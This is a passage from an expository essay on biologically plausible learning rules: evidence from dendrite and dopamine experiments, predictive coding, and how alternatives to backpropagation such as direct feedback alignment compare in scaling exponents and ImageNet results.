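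This experiment is the best evidence so far that the cortex can send different teaching signals to different neurons. It counts against the idea that the cortex learns only from broadcast rewards. It is weaker evidence for backpropagation, which requires each signal to have the right size as well as the right direction. The chosen neurons controlled the display directly, so the experiment did not test whether credit can pass back through several layers. Inhibiting the dendrites might also have impaired learning in some other way, for example by making the neurons harder to excite.

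Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, imaged single synapses in the motor cortex of mice as they spent two weeks learning to press a lever after a tone to get water. According to Dolan (2025), in *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*, one sensor lit up when a synapse received the chemical signal glutamate, and another tracked calcium in the receiving neuron. The researchers could therefore compare each synapse's input with its neuron's output.

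Wright and colleagues found that synapses on a neuron's basal dendrites strengthened if they were active when the neuron fired, as Hebb's rule predicts. Synapses on its apical dendrites strengthened if they were active at the same time as their neighbours, whether or not the neuron fired. When the researchers prevented some of the neurons from firing, basal synapses stopped strengthening as they normally would, but apical synapses were unaffected. A single neuron therefore uses at least two learning rules, whereas most artificial networks apply one rule to every connection.

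These neurons could still compute something like a gradient. Wright and colleagues measured which patterns of activity predict that a synapse will strengthen, but not what information the activity carries. If feedback about errors reaches the apical dendrites through clusters of neighbouring synapses, one system of credit assignment could produce both their results and the MIT results. Wright and Komiyama (2025) say in *Your brain doesn’t learn the way we thought* that they do not know exactly why or how different groups of dendrites use different rules.

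For dendrites to calculate errors, they must carry information that differs from the neuron's output. Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, looked for such a difference in mice that were learning to lick left or right after a sound. According to a reviewer's summary in eLife's *Peer review process*, activity in the tufts closely followed the sound that indicated the direction, while activity in the cell bodies was more spread out and coincided more often with the tongue moving and touching the water port. The tufts and cell bodies therefore carry different information, but a response to that sound is not the same as an error signal.

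### What dopamine signals

Dopamine has had a clearer place in theories of learning than dendrites. Since the 1990s, most neuroscientists have held that brief bursts of dopamine signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. A simple learner updates its expectation V after each reward r by

V ← V + α × (r − V)

where α is the learning rate. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* cites a large body of support for this view, from recordings of dopamine and from experiments that control dopamine neurons with light.

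In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that dopamine signals causal association instead. On their account, the brain learns mainly when a reward arrives, by working backwards to what came before it. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times, and food follows it 20 times and never comes without it. The tone is a poor predictor of food, which follows it only a fifth of the time, but working backwards from the food makes the tone a promising candidate for the cause, because it preceded every delivery.

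The two accounts often predict the same bursts of dopamine but can differ about timing. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that in Jeong's model, ANCCR, the memory of an earlier event fades more slowly when the usual interval between rewards is longer.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested how the time between rewards affects learning. The researchers trained thirty mice to expect a drop of sugar water after a quarter-second tone. One group had 50 trials a day, 60 seconds apart, and the other had six, 600 seconds apart. The researchers judged that a mouse had learned when it began licking after the tone but before the sugar arrived.

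| | 60 seconds between trials | 600 seconds between trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trials before dopamine responded to the tone | 36 | 3.6 |
| Trials before the mouse licked in anticipation | 94 | 8.8 |

Mice given a tenth as many trials learned about ten times as much from each one, so they needed about the same total time as the other group. The same pattern appeared with intervals of 30 and 300 seconds between trials. It also appeared with shocks instead of rewards, where tripling the interval cut the number of trials needed to a third.

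An error-based learner can match this result if its learning rate rises in proportion to the interval. For example, 100 minutes of training raise V from 0 to 0.63 with one-minute intervals and a rate of 0.01, and to 0.65 with ten-minute intervals and a rate of 0.1. The backward-looking model predicts this proportionality, but the standard model does not, because it leaves the learning rate free. The experiment is therefore good evidence against standard versions of the error theory, though not against every possible version. Jeong also co-wrote the new study, so it is not a fully independent test of the 2022 proposal.

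The result also complicates comparisons with neural scaling laws, which are expressed in terms of the number of examples. In these mice, removing nine out of ten examples did not slow learning, as long as total training time stayed the same.

Other evidence favours the older theory. Qian and colleagues taught mice to associate a cue with a reward, then gave them extra rewards. The extra rewards weakened the original association more when they came without any cue than when a different cue preceded them. The original cue preceded neither kind of extra reward, so this difference is hard to explain if mice learn by looking back from rewards to cues. It seems to fit a forward-looking learner better. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that the mice may have treated the two cues as partly alike, so that when the extra rewards were cued, every reward still followed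 a similar cue. Animals do generalise in this way, but the argument would be stronger if the generalisation had been measured in the same mice.

Both theories may also be too narrow about what dopamine responds to. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers artificially activated dopamine neurons while rats learned. The rats learned what followed the cues, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves, contrary to the simplest error theory.

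Measurements of synapses have not settled whether dopamine signals a reward prediction error or a more general sensory prediction error. *A New Framework for Cortico-Striatal Plasticity* derived rules for the synapses between cortex and striatum from laboratory data, and found them consistent with either. So although it is well established that dopamine guides learning, an engineer who wanted to copy its role would still have to choose between rival algorithms.

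### Letting activity settle before synapses change

Backpropagation calculates how each connection should change without first changing the network's activity. In another family of theories, activity first shifts towards the right answer, and the connections then change to make the new activity easier to produce. Montanari and colleagues describe the general pattern as fast changes in activity followed by slower changes in connections.

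Predictive coding is the best-known example. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and any mismatch is a local error. When the network receives both an input and the correct output, the activity of its middle units adjusts until the total squared error is as small as possible. Each connection then changes in proportion to the activity at one end and the remaining error at the other. In 2024, Yuhang Song, Beren Millidge and colleagues named the broader principle, that activity settles before connections change, prospective configuration, because the activity settles into roughly the pattern the network should produce after learning.

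They illustrated it with a bear that fishes for salmon. When the bear sees a river, it expects to hear water and smell fish. One day its ears are injured, so it sees the river and smells the fish but hears nothing. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell.

Suppose that sight activates one middle unit, which predicts both sound and smell, and that all three connections have a strength of 1. The total error depends on the middle unit's activity h:

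E = ½ × [(h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)²]

The three terms are the mismatches with sight, sound and smell. E is lowest when h is 2/3, so the middle unit settles there before any connection changes. The connection from sight and the connection to sound then weaken, while the connection to smell strengthens and makes up for most of the loss. Backpropagation also weakens those first two connections, but it leaves the connection to smell unchanged because the smell was predicted correctly. The table shows one learning step for each method, with step sizes chosen so that both reduce the expected sound by the same amount.

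| | Expected sound | Expected smell |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| After settling first | 0.81 | 0.97 |

Backpropagation would repair the damage to smell on later trials, but an animal may not get many. Song and colleagues argued that letting neural activity settle before changing the connections suits animals, which must learn from one experience at a time without losing what they already know.

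Song and colleagues also tested backpropagation, and a method in which the network's activity settles before its connections change, against published experiments on behaviour. In one experiment, rats learned that a noise and a light together came before a shock. When the experimenters then repeatedly showed the light alone without a shock, the rats became more afraid of the noise. Backpropagation in a simple network has trouble reproducing this result. The noise was absent during the second stage, so its own connection would not change, and any later connection it shared with the light would weaken. Song and colleagues reported that a network whose activity settled first reproduced the increase in fear.

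In one experiment, people chose between two options, one of which paid better, and the better option sometimes switched. After losing with one option, people expected more from the other, even though they had not just tried it. A network that let its activity settle before changing its weights learned this link between the options, while the same network trained by backpropagation did not.

These results favour settling first over backpropagation in small networks of the same design. Other theories explain the same behaviour, however, so the results do not show that the cortex works this way. For example, the rats might have compared the noise with the light only during the test. A larger backpropagation network with a memory of recent trials could also learn that the two options tend to swap. More direct evidence would be a recording in which cortical activity moved towards its later, learned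 pattern before the synapses changed.

Predictive coding in its usual form still has a biological difficulty, because it needs feedback connections that match the forward ones. This matching is easier to achieve because both connections in a pair have access to the same activity and error, so they could change together. Other models do not need matching connections. Scardecchia (2025), in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, designed a network that settles into a state influenced by both the input and the answer. A local rule then reinforces that state. The network learned to classify images of handwritten digits without calculating or approximating a gradient.

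### One algorithm or several?

Byrnes's case for a simple algorithm depends on the cortex learning in much the same way throughout. Evidence that one area of cortex can learn from very different kinds of input supports this. In the ferret experiments that Dean and colleagues cited, auditory cortex learned to process vision. In people who have been blind from an early age, the visual cortex responds when they read Braille, and in 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues showed that briefly disrupting it with magnetic pulses caused reading errors.

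As with the ferrets, this flexibility doesn't prove that there is a uniform rule. Wright and colleagues' results mean that synapses don't all use the same rule, so "one algorithm" could at most mean that every area uses the same combination of rules.

Few experiments bear on whether different areas of the cortex learn in the same way. Wright and colleagues studied one type of neuron in the motor cortex and found that synapses on both the apical and basal dendrites strengthened during learning. Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, studied the same type in the auditory cortex of mice that had learned to fear a sound. They found that the apical tufts responded more strongly after learning but the basal dendrites did not. The two areas might learn differently, but the results could also differ because of the task or the measurements,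 since Wright's team tracked single synapses and Godenzini's tracked the responses of dendrites.

Cortical areas also differ in structure. The motor cortex has only a thin version of the layer that receives most sensory input elsewhere, and in monkeys, pyramidal neurons in the prefrontal cortex have many more synapses than those in the primary visual cortex. Nobody has shown that these differences are only different settings of one design, though an engineer might see them that way. For comparisons between apes and humans, this question matters most in the prefrontal cortex.

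The case for several learning algorithms is much stronger outside the cortex. The hippocampus can store an event after a single experience, while the basal ganglia use dopamine to learn which actions lead to reward. In the cerebellum, each Purkinje cell receives one powerful climbing fibre, which tends to fire when a movement goes wrong. In the standard account, this firing weakens other synapses on the cell that were active at about the same time.

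Even in the cerebellum, where the wiring is unusually regular, researchers disagree about the details of how it learns. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* discusses a proposal that synapses weaken only when one climbing-fibre signal accompanies a movement and another follows the error, but notes that this conflicts with existing data on eye movements. The cerebellum holds about four-fifths of human neurons, so anyone who used neuron counts to match an artificial network to "the brain's learning algorithm" would mostly be counting cells that don't use the cortex's learning rules.

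### Whether the rules change with brain size

Experiments on living animals have shown that cortical neurons use more than one rule for changing their synapses, and that individual neurons can receive their own teaching signals. The claim that these processes together approximate a gradient still comes from models. It is plausible, because a brain that changed billions of synapses without gradient information would probably learn very slowly. But no experiment has compared the synaptic changes across a whole circuit with the changes that would reduce its error fastest.

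Almost all of this evidence comes from mice and rats. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, less than a thousandth of the human number. In 2010, Guilherme Testa-Silva and colleagues found spike-timing plasticity in living human hippocampal tissue that surgeons had removed from patients. The human synapses responded to a wider range of spike timings than rodent synapses typically do. This hints that learning rules may differ between species, but it compares tissue from patients with tissue from healthy animals, and humans and rodents differ in much more than brain size.

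No experiment has shown whether any learning rule changes with brain size. A convincing test would measure the same kind of synapse, during the same task, in several related species with brains of different sizes, or in animals bred for larger brains. If the rules improved with size, some of the gain that forecasters attribute to size would come from a better algorithm.

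## Do more brain-like learning rules scale differently?

Nobody has compared a learning rule across brains of different sizes, but engineers can run a similar test on artificial networks. They train the same design at several sizes, both with backpropagation and with a more brain-like rule, and compare the scaling exponents, which measure how fast error falls as the networks get larger. If brains benefit from size because of how they learn, the more brain-like rule should have the better exponent. In the most direct comparison so far, its exponent was much worse than backpropagation's.

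### Random feedback in language models

Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues (2022) tested direct feedback alignment in *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation*. This rule multiplies the output error by a fixed set of random numbers and sends the result directly to every layer, so it doesn't need the matching feedback connections that make backpropagation hard for a brain to carry out.

Leaving out the learning rate, the two rules change the connections into layer i as follows:

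Backpropagation: ΔWᵢ = −[(Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ δᵢ₊₁) ⊙ f′(aᵢ)] hᵢ₋₁ᵀ

Direct feedback alignment: ΔWᵢ = −[(B e) ⊙ f′(aᵢ)] hᵢ₋₁ᵀ

Only the first term inside the square brackets differs. Backpropagation passes the next layer's error signal, δᵢ₊₁, backwards through that layer's own connections, Wᵢ₊₁. Direct feedback alignment instead uses the output error e (the output minus the right answer) and the fixed random numbers B. In both formulas, f′(aᵢ) is how strongly each unit responds to a small change in its input, and hᵢ₋₁ is the activity of the layer below. ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and ᵀ means swapping a table's rows and columns.

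In the four-connection network from the first section, backpropagation changed the two input connections in the ratio 0.24 to 0.60. Direct feedback alignment multiplies the shortfall of 0.6 by random numbers instead. If those numbers are 0.7 and 0.3, it changes the connections in the ratio 0.42 to 0.18. The direction of this change is about 45 degrees from the best direction, so it still reduces the error. Random numbers of −0.7 and −0.3 would reverse both changes and increase the error.

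Training can recover from such a bad start because the forward connections adapt to the feedback. Suppose the feedback to a middle unit is negative, so the rule pushes the unit's activity down whenever the output is too low. Once that activity is negative, the ordinary update for the output connection pushes its strength below zero too. A negative activity multiplied by a negative strength raises the output. The forward connection now has the same sign as the feedback, so later changes point closer to the gradient.

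Filipovich and colleagues trained language models with 57 million to 509 million parameters on 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English web text. The models used a transformer design like GPT-3's, and the researchers tuned the training settings separately for each learning rule. As a control, they also trained models in which only the top block of layers learned, while everything below kept its random starting connection strengths. They fitted a power law to the lowest loss each method reached at each level of compute.

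| Method | Fitted exponent | Fall in loss from ten times the compute | Compute needed for a 15% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | −0.071 | 15% | 10 times |
| Direct feedback alignment | −0.040 | 9% | about 60 times |
| Only the top block learns | −0.019 | 4% | about 5,500 times |

Direct feedback alignment did clearly better than the control, so the lower layers were learning something useful. But backpropagation had both a better offset and a better exponent, so it reached a lower loss at every budget and its lead grew with scale.

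The models shared their data, their objective and almost all of their architecture, so the learning rule is the likely cause of the gap. This is evidence against the loosest view of similarity, that any flexible learner with enough compute should follow about the same curve. It also seems to conflict with *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), which assumes that exponents are fixed and asks researchers to explain the coefficients instead. That assumption may hold for networks that train well but not for those whose lower layers learn poorly. The control, an extreme case of poor learning, had the worst exponent.

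Using less compute per training step would not close the gap. Backpropagation's compute divides about equally between running the network forwards, passing the error back, and updating the connections. Direct feedback alignment can skip most of the work of passing the error back, which saves about a third of the compute. Filipovich and colleagues counted the full saving, although their version still did some of that work. Even when they assumed that it needed only a third of backpropagation's compute, backpropagation still performed better at every level of compute. Reducing compute by a constant factor improves the offset but doesn't change the exponent.

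Comparing exponents between studies is much less safe. Branwen's essay used a published exponent of −0.048 for language models trained by backpropagation, which is closer to the other study's −0.040 for direct feedback alignment than to its −0.071 for backpropagation. Someone who compared the two studies might wrongly conclude that direct feedback alignment scales almost as well as backpropagation. Even the choice of which parameters to count can change an exponent. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), one exponent for how quickly the best model size grows with compute moved from 0.56 to 0.75 when the researchers changed only that choice.

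### How far the result reaches

The largest model in the test was only nine times the size of the smallest. By the usual formula, training it with backpropagation took about 9 × 10^19 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 200,000 times as many. A curve that is straight over a small range may bend at larger scales. Filipovich and colleagues also fitted curves that fall towards zero loss. No model can predict text perfectly, and allowing for a minimum loss would change the exponents.

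They tested a hybrid rule, which sent random feedback to the top of each block of layers and used ordinary backpropagation within the block. They trained the last block entirely by backpropagation. They also ignored the network's shortcut connections when sending errors back, and replaced the slope of each unit's response with a smoother one. They made these changes because the standard version did worse. A purer, more brain-like version would therefore probably have had a higher loss, but nobody has measured its scaling exponent.

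The paper does not report how far the weight changes pointed from the gradient, so the result has two possible explanations. Random feedback may have followed the gradient less closely in larger models. In that case the poor exponent is specific to this approximation, and a rule that stayed equally accurate as networks grew might scale as well as backpropagation. Alternatively, the accuracy may have stayed the same, and the same error in direction may harm performance more in a larger network. That problem would be more general, and it would also affect the brain if the brain only roughly follows a gradient.

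### An earlier dispute about images

Before anyone fitted a scaling exponent, researchers argued about single scores on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Random guessing is 0.1% accurate. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues reported what they believed was the first test of brain-inspired learning rules at this scale.

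They studied two families of rules, feedback alignment and target propagation. Feedback alignment, a predecessor of the rule that Filipovich and colleagues used, passes errors back one layer at a time, as backpropagation does, but through fixed random connections. Target propagation trains separate feedback connections to run the network roughly in reverse. Starting from the correct output, these connections compute the activity each layer should have had, and each layer learns to produce it.

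Both families did well on handwritten digits, and some versions came close to backpropagation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Both almost completely failed on ImageNet, where feedback alignment reached 6.9% accuracy and the best version of target propagation reached 1.7%, compared with 28.6% for backpropagation in the same network.

Backpropagation itself scored low because Bartunov and colleagues had made the network more brain-like. A convolutional network, the ordinary kind for images, applies the same small filter at every position in the picture. In a brain, that would require many separate neurons to keep identical synapses. The researchers instead gave each position its own connections, which used so much memory that they had to make the network smaller. They could not run direct feedback alignment on ImageNet because its random connections did not fit in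 their graphics card's memory.

In *Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested a different rule, sign-symmetry, on ordinary image networks. Each feedback connection copies the sign of its forward partner but not its strength. In the four-connection network, this would give the two middle units equal feedback, as in the last section's example, where the change was only about 23 degrees from the best direction.

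Xiao and colleagues used ResNet-18, which has 18 layers, and the older and shallower AlexNet. These are the ImageNet accuracies from both papers, calculated from the errors they report:

| Learning rule | Bartunov's network | AlexNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 28.6% | 50.9% | 66.9% |
| Sign-symmetry | not tested | 52.4% | 62.1% |
| Feedback alignment | 6.9% | 6.6% | 9.5% |
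| Feedback alignment, with backpropagation in the last layer | not tested | not tested | 27.0% |

Sign-symmetry came within five percentage points of backpropagation in ResNet-18 and slightly beat it in AlexNet. The gap was somewhat larger on the harder task of finding and labelling several objects in one picture, though Xiao and colleagues used settings that others had chosen to suit backpropagation.

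Backpropagation gained 38 percentage points from replacing Bartunov's network with ResNet-18, while plain feedback alignment gained fewer than three. So most of what Xiao and colleagues recovered came from giving the feedback the right signs rather than from using a better network. The unequal gains also hint at the pattern Filipovich and colleagues later measured in language models, where changes that help backpropagation help random feedback much less.

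Methods whose feedback is even closer to backpropagation's perform better still. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) describes Weight Mirror, a 2019 method in which the feedback connections learn to line up with the forward ones. In ResNet-50, a larger network, it reached 76.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.1% for backpropagation. A brain might be able to do something similar. But a rule that succeeds by closely imitating backpropagation should also scale like backpropagation, so its success is no reason to expect steeper, brain-like gains from size.

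### The largest results by 2026

In an August 2026 survey, Al Mubasher and Awad collected the strongest result they could find for each family of learning rules. They distinguish rules that send some form of error back through the network, however distorted, from strictly local rules, which send none. Every rule that comes close to backpropagation on a large task sends errors back. Al Mubasher and Awad say they would revise this conclusion if a strictly local rule matched backpropagation on full ImageNet, or in a GPT-class language model, with similar training compute, but they knew of no such result.

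The table combines their findings with the language-model test and a newer result for predictive coding. Percentages are ImageNet accuracies unless noted otherwise.

| Learning rule | Largest result | Backpropagation for comparison | Exponent or single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct feedback alignment | Language models of 509 million parameters | Lower loss at every budget | Exponent |
| Weight Mirror | 76.6% in ResNet-50 | 77.1% | Single score |
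| Product feedback alignment | 69.3% in ResNet-18 | 69.7% | Single score |
| Equilibrium propagation in a predictive coding network | 66.2% with 10 layers | 67.7% | Single score |
| Forward-Forward | 26.2% | 76.2% in a standard ResNet-50 | Single score |
| Dendritic localized learning | CIFAR-100 and small parts of ImageNet | Similar scores | Single scores |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | 95% on handwritten digits, with 6,400 excitatory neurons | None given | Single score |

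Product feedback alignment is another way of making feedback match the forward connections without copying them. Forward-Forward trains each layer to make its own measure of success high for real examples and low for false ones. Of all these rules, only direct feedback alignment has a measured scaling exponent. The others have a score at one size or a few scores on different tasks, which isn't enough to estimate an exponent.

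#### Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation

The survey lists no result on full ImageNet for predictive coding or equilibrium propagation, but a team at the company Rain AI had reported one that combined the two methods two months earlier. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a ten-layer predictive coding network, in which activity settles before the connections change.

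Equilibrium propagation trains such a network by disturbing it. The network first settles with only the input present. The experimenter then nudges the output slightly towards the right answer and lets the network settle again. Each connection changes according to the difference between the two settled states. As the nudge becomes smaller, these changes approach the exact gradient, so this is another rule that works by approximating backpropagation. The best version in the paper used two nudges, one towards the answer and one away from it, which makes the approximation more accurate.

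Some important differences between methods did not show up on small tasks. Most predictive coding studies fix the network's output at the right answer instead of nudging it toward that answer. Kerjan and colleagues found that the two methods did about equally well on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small pictures, but that nudging did much better on a shrunken version of ImageNet.

The gap to backpropagation was also larger on the largest task. It was about 0.2 percentage points in a five-layer network on the shrunken pictures and about 1.5 points in the ten-layer network on full-size ones. Two results from different networks and different pictures aren't enough to estimate a scaling exponent, but they show why a near tie on a small task is weak evidence about scaling.

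Depth is a particular problem for networks that have to settle. Kerjan and colleagues found that the best number of settling steps was about the number of layers, so a deeper network needs more steps for every picture. *μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) also reports that activity tends to fade away or explode as it passes through many layers, and that wide or deep networks settle very slowly, like a ball rolling towards the lowest point of a long, narrow valley.

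Innocenti and colleagues solved the fading and exploding by rescaling the connections according to the network's width and depth. They could then train networks with up to 128 layers, and settings that worked in small networks also worked in larger ones, which greatly reduces the search for good settings. However, they tested the networks only on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, reaching about 98% and 89% accuracy. Much shallower networks can learn these tasks, so the result shows that very deep predictive coding networks can learn reliably, but not how much they gain from depth.

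#### Dendrites and spikes

The learning rules closest to biology have the least evidence at scale. Al Mubasher and Awad describe dendritic localized learning, a 2025 rule modelled on dendrites, as competitive with backpropagation in several kinds of network, including transformers. But it has been tested only on tasks up to small subsets of ImageNet, which are about as difficult as the tasks on which Bartunov and colleagues' rules still looked promising. The best-known success of spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which neuroscientists have observed in real synapses, is in recognizing handwritten digits.

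Networks of spiking units have gone much further, with one reaching 85.7% on ImageNet with 65 million parameters. These networks send signals somewhat as a brain does, but they learn by backpropagation, much as other artificial networks do. A unit either spikes or does not, so a small change in its input usually has no effect on its output, which leaves backpropagation without a useful gradient. Engineers therefore use a surrogate gradient, which treats the unit during the backward pass as if its output changed smoothly with its input.

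#### Local learning in language models

Some engineers want local learning because, if parts of a model can learn separately, many weak computers could train a model too large for any one of them. A common method divides the model into blocks, gives each block its own prediction task, and passes no error signals between blocks. A block that learns only for its own task may discard information that later blocks need.

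*Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies how the gap between block-local learning and backpropagation depends on the number of blocks and on model size, using models with 125 million to 400 million parameters. *SOLO* (2026) applies local learning to language models with a billion parameters, about twice the size of the largest model in the 2022 test. Work like this could show how a more local method scales in the kind of model that forecasters care about. But block-local learning is much less restrictive than synapse-local learning, because each block can still contain several layers and millions of connections that learn by backpropagation.

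### Would different hardware help?

Backpropagation mostly requires multiplying large matrices, which the graphics processors most researchers use do very well in parallel. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that sparse, local updates at irregular times make poor use of these processors. A brain-like rule can therefore look slow or inefficient partly because it is running on hardware better suited to backpropagation.

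One alternative is optical hardware, which Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, used to help train networks by direct feedback alignment, including a language transformer that learned from film dialogue. Another is the neuromorphic chip, which stores connection strengths next to the circuits that use them, as a brain does. Some of these chips can change their connections with local rules, but engineers still train large spiking networks on graphics processors and then move them to the chips, because they have no local rule that learns well enough at that size.

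Cheaper hardware would make up for a worse exponent only temporarily. Suppose backpropagation and direct feedback alignment had equal losses at some budget, and a new chip then made direct feedback alignment a thousand times cheaper. With the exponents Filipovich and colleagues measured, backpropagation would catch up once both budgets had grown about 7,000-fold. The increase in training budget from their largest model to GPT-4 was much greater than that. Hardware could keep direct feedback alignment ahead for longer only if it also improved the exponent, for example by making a more accurate version affordable.

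### What a failure says about the brain

If one of these rules scales badly, that result applies only to that approximation, with those settings, on that task and hardware. The brain may use a rule that nobody has tried. It also uses several rules at once, in neurons with more internal structure than artificial units. These experiments usually replace only one part of a system that engineers have spent decades adapting to backpropagation. Even a small redesign can matter. For example, using backpropagation in only the last layer roughly tripled the score of feedback alignment in ResNet-18. *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (2026) proposes another modification, and the rule's exponent might still improve.

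The tasks may also favour backpropagation. An ImageNet network typically sees each labelled photograph dozens of times in a shuffled order, whereas an animal experiences events once, in sequence and usually without labels. Song and colleagues argued that letting neural activity settle before the weights change suits the animal's kind of learning, so a rule that works this way could do badly on ImageNet and still suit a brain.

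But these excuses have limits. Bartunov and colleagues argue that the brain must have a powerful general way of learning, because people learn many difficult tasks that evolution never prepared them for. A proposed rule that cannot learn hard tasks in a plain network is therefore either incomplete or needs help from some other feature of the brain. On this argument, direct feedback alignment by itself is a poor candidate for the cortex's learning rule, even if neurons could implement it easily.

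The experiments also don't support the hope that a more brain-like rule will improve faster with scale. The best-performing of these rules closely approximate backpropagation, and the only one with a measured scaling exponent gains less from scale than backpropagation does. An undiscovered rule of the kind Byrnes expects could still do better, but nobody can test it yet.

Existing learning rules would allow a more informative test. Researchers could train the same language model at several sizes with random feedback, sign-symmetry, Weight Mirror and backpropagation, and measure both the scaling exponent and the angle between each rule's updates and the gradient. If the exponents were equal whenever the angle stayed constant across sizes, a brain with only a rough estimate of the gradient could scale as well as backpropagation. If the exponent worsened whenever the updates followed the gradient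 less accurately, a brain that scaled well would need either very accurate credit assignment or some other way to learn.

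## Which other features of a learning system change how it scales?

The random-feedback experiments changed how a network learns and kept almost everything else the same. But a brain also differs from a language model in its architecture, its objective and what it experiences, and any of these differences might affect how much performance improves with size. Theorists disagree about which of them should matter because they disagree about what determines scaling exponents.

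### Theories of the exponent

#### Finer divisions of the data

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) derives a formula from the theory (see the first section) that a larger network does better because it divides its data more finely. The paper starts from the idea that complicated data often vary in only a few independent ways. A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but a set of photographs of one person might differ only in the angle of the head, the lighting and the expression. The number of these independent ways is called the data's intrinsic dimension, d.

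Suppose a network has to learn a smooth function of d quantities, each between 0 and 1. It can cut the space of possible inputs into small cubes with sides of length s, which takes N = s^(−d) cubes, and fit a flat surface to the function inside each one. The gap between a smooth curve and a flat surface shrinks with the square of s, so the squared error shrinks with its fourth power. If every cube uses the same number of parameters, N also measures the size of the network, and the loss is proportional to

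s⁴ = N^(−4/d)

With two dimensions, halving the sides of the cubes takes four times as many cubes and cuts the loss to a sixteenth, so the exponent is 2. With eight dimensions, the same improvement takes 256 times as many cubes, so the exponent is only 0.5.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training small networks to imitate other networks with between 2 and 19 inputs, and the exponents were close to 4/d. The formula fits language less well. The known exponent of about 0.076 implies a d of about 53, but they measured a d of at least 90 in the activity of GPT-type models. They treat 4/d as a minimum, because data with a simple structure can be easier to learn than their dimension suggests. The language result therefore doesn't contradict the theory, but the theory leaves much of the exponent unexplained. Yasaman Bahri and colleagues later extended the theory to cover limits on data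 as well as on parameters.

If this theory is right, a network's resemblance to the brain affects its scaling exponent only by helping it find a lower-dimensional description of the data. A child and a language model also learn from different data, so the same learning algorithm could have a different exponent in each.

#### Skills in order of usefulness

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023) proposes instead that a network learns separate facts and skills, starting with the most useful. Some are needed for far more predictions than others, and if these frequencies follow a power law, the loss does too.

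For example, suppose the second most useful skill comes up a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on. If every case requires exactly one skill, a network with the first 10 skills fails in about 5.8% of cases, and one with the first 100 fails in about 0.6%. If each skill takes the same number of parameters, a network ten times larger has about a tenth of the loss, so the exponent for size is 1. Extra data help less. The hundredth skill comes up a hundredth as often as the tenth, so it takes a hundred times as much data to provide enough examples of it. Cutting the loss to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times the data, which makes the exponent for data 0.5. In general, if the exponent for size is α, the exponent for data is α ÷ (α + 1).

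Michaud and colleagues found this pattern in networks that learned 500 artificial puzzles with suitable frequencies. For real language models the evidence is tentative, because nobody has a list of the skills that predicting text requires. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for size accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

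On this account, the scaling exponent depends mainly on how often a learner needs each skill, and little on the brain's wiring. The objective could have a large effect, because predicting text rewards skills in proportion to how often they help with the next word, whereas an animal may benefit most from a skill it uses twice in its life, such as escaping a fire.

#### Reshaping features

Neither theory says much about how a network finds useful features, the patterns that its middle units respond to. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, compared networks that keep their random starting features with networks that reshape them during training. They describe the difficulty of a task by a number β, which is lower for tasks that suit the starting features badly. With fixed features, the loss falls with training time as t^(−β). If β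 is below 1 and the network can reshape its features, the exponent becomes

2β ÷ (1 + β)

With β = 0.5, for example, the exponent for training time rises from 0.5 to 0.67, so training a thousand times longer divides the loss by 100 instead of 32. The exponent nearly doubles on the hardest tasks, but on easy ones (β above 1) reshaping features improves only the offset. The exponent for the number of parameters stays the same on all tasks, so reshaping features can increase the return from training time and compute, but not from size alone.

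Bordelon and colleagues found that their formula fitted networks trained on about a million handwritten digits. On a set of small colour photographs it fitted at first, but the networks later improved faster than it predicted. In the control for the random-feedback test, only the top block of a language model learned, and the exponent was much worse. The theory is consistent with a worse exponent, but only by a factor of two at most, and the gap was nearly fourfold.

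Learning rules matter more in this theory than in the other two. A brain whose deep layers learned useful features should scale differently from one whose deep layers stayed nearly random. But backpropagation also reshapes features throughout a network, so if the brain's deep layers do learn useful features, that would be a reason for brains and ordinary deep networks to scale alike.

#### The form of the output

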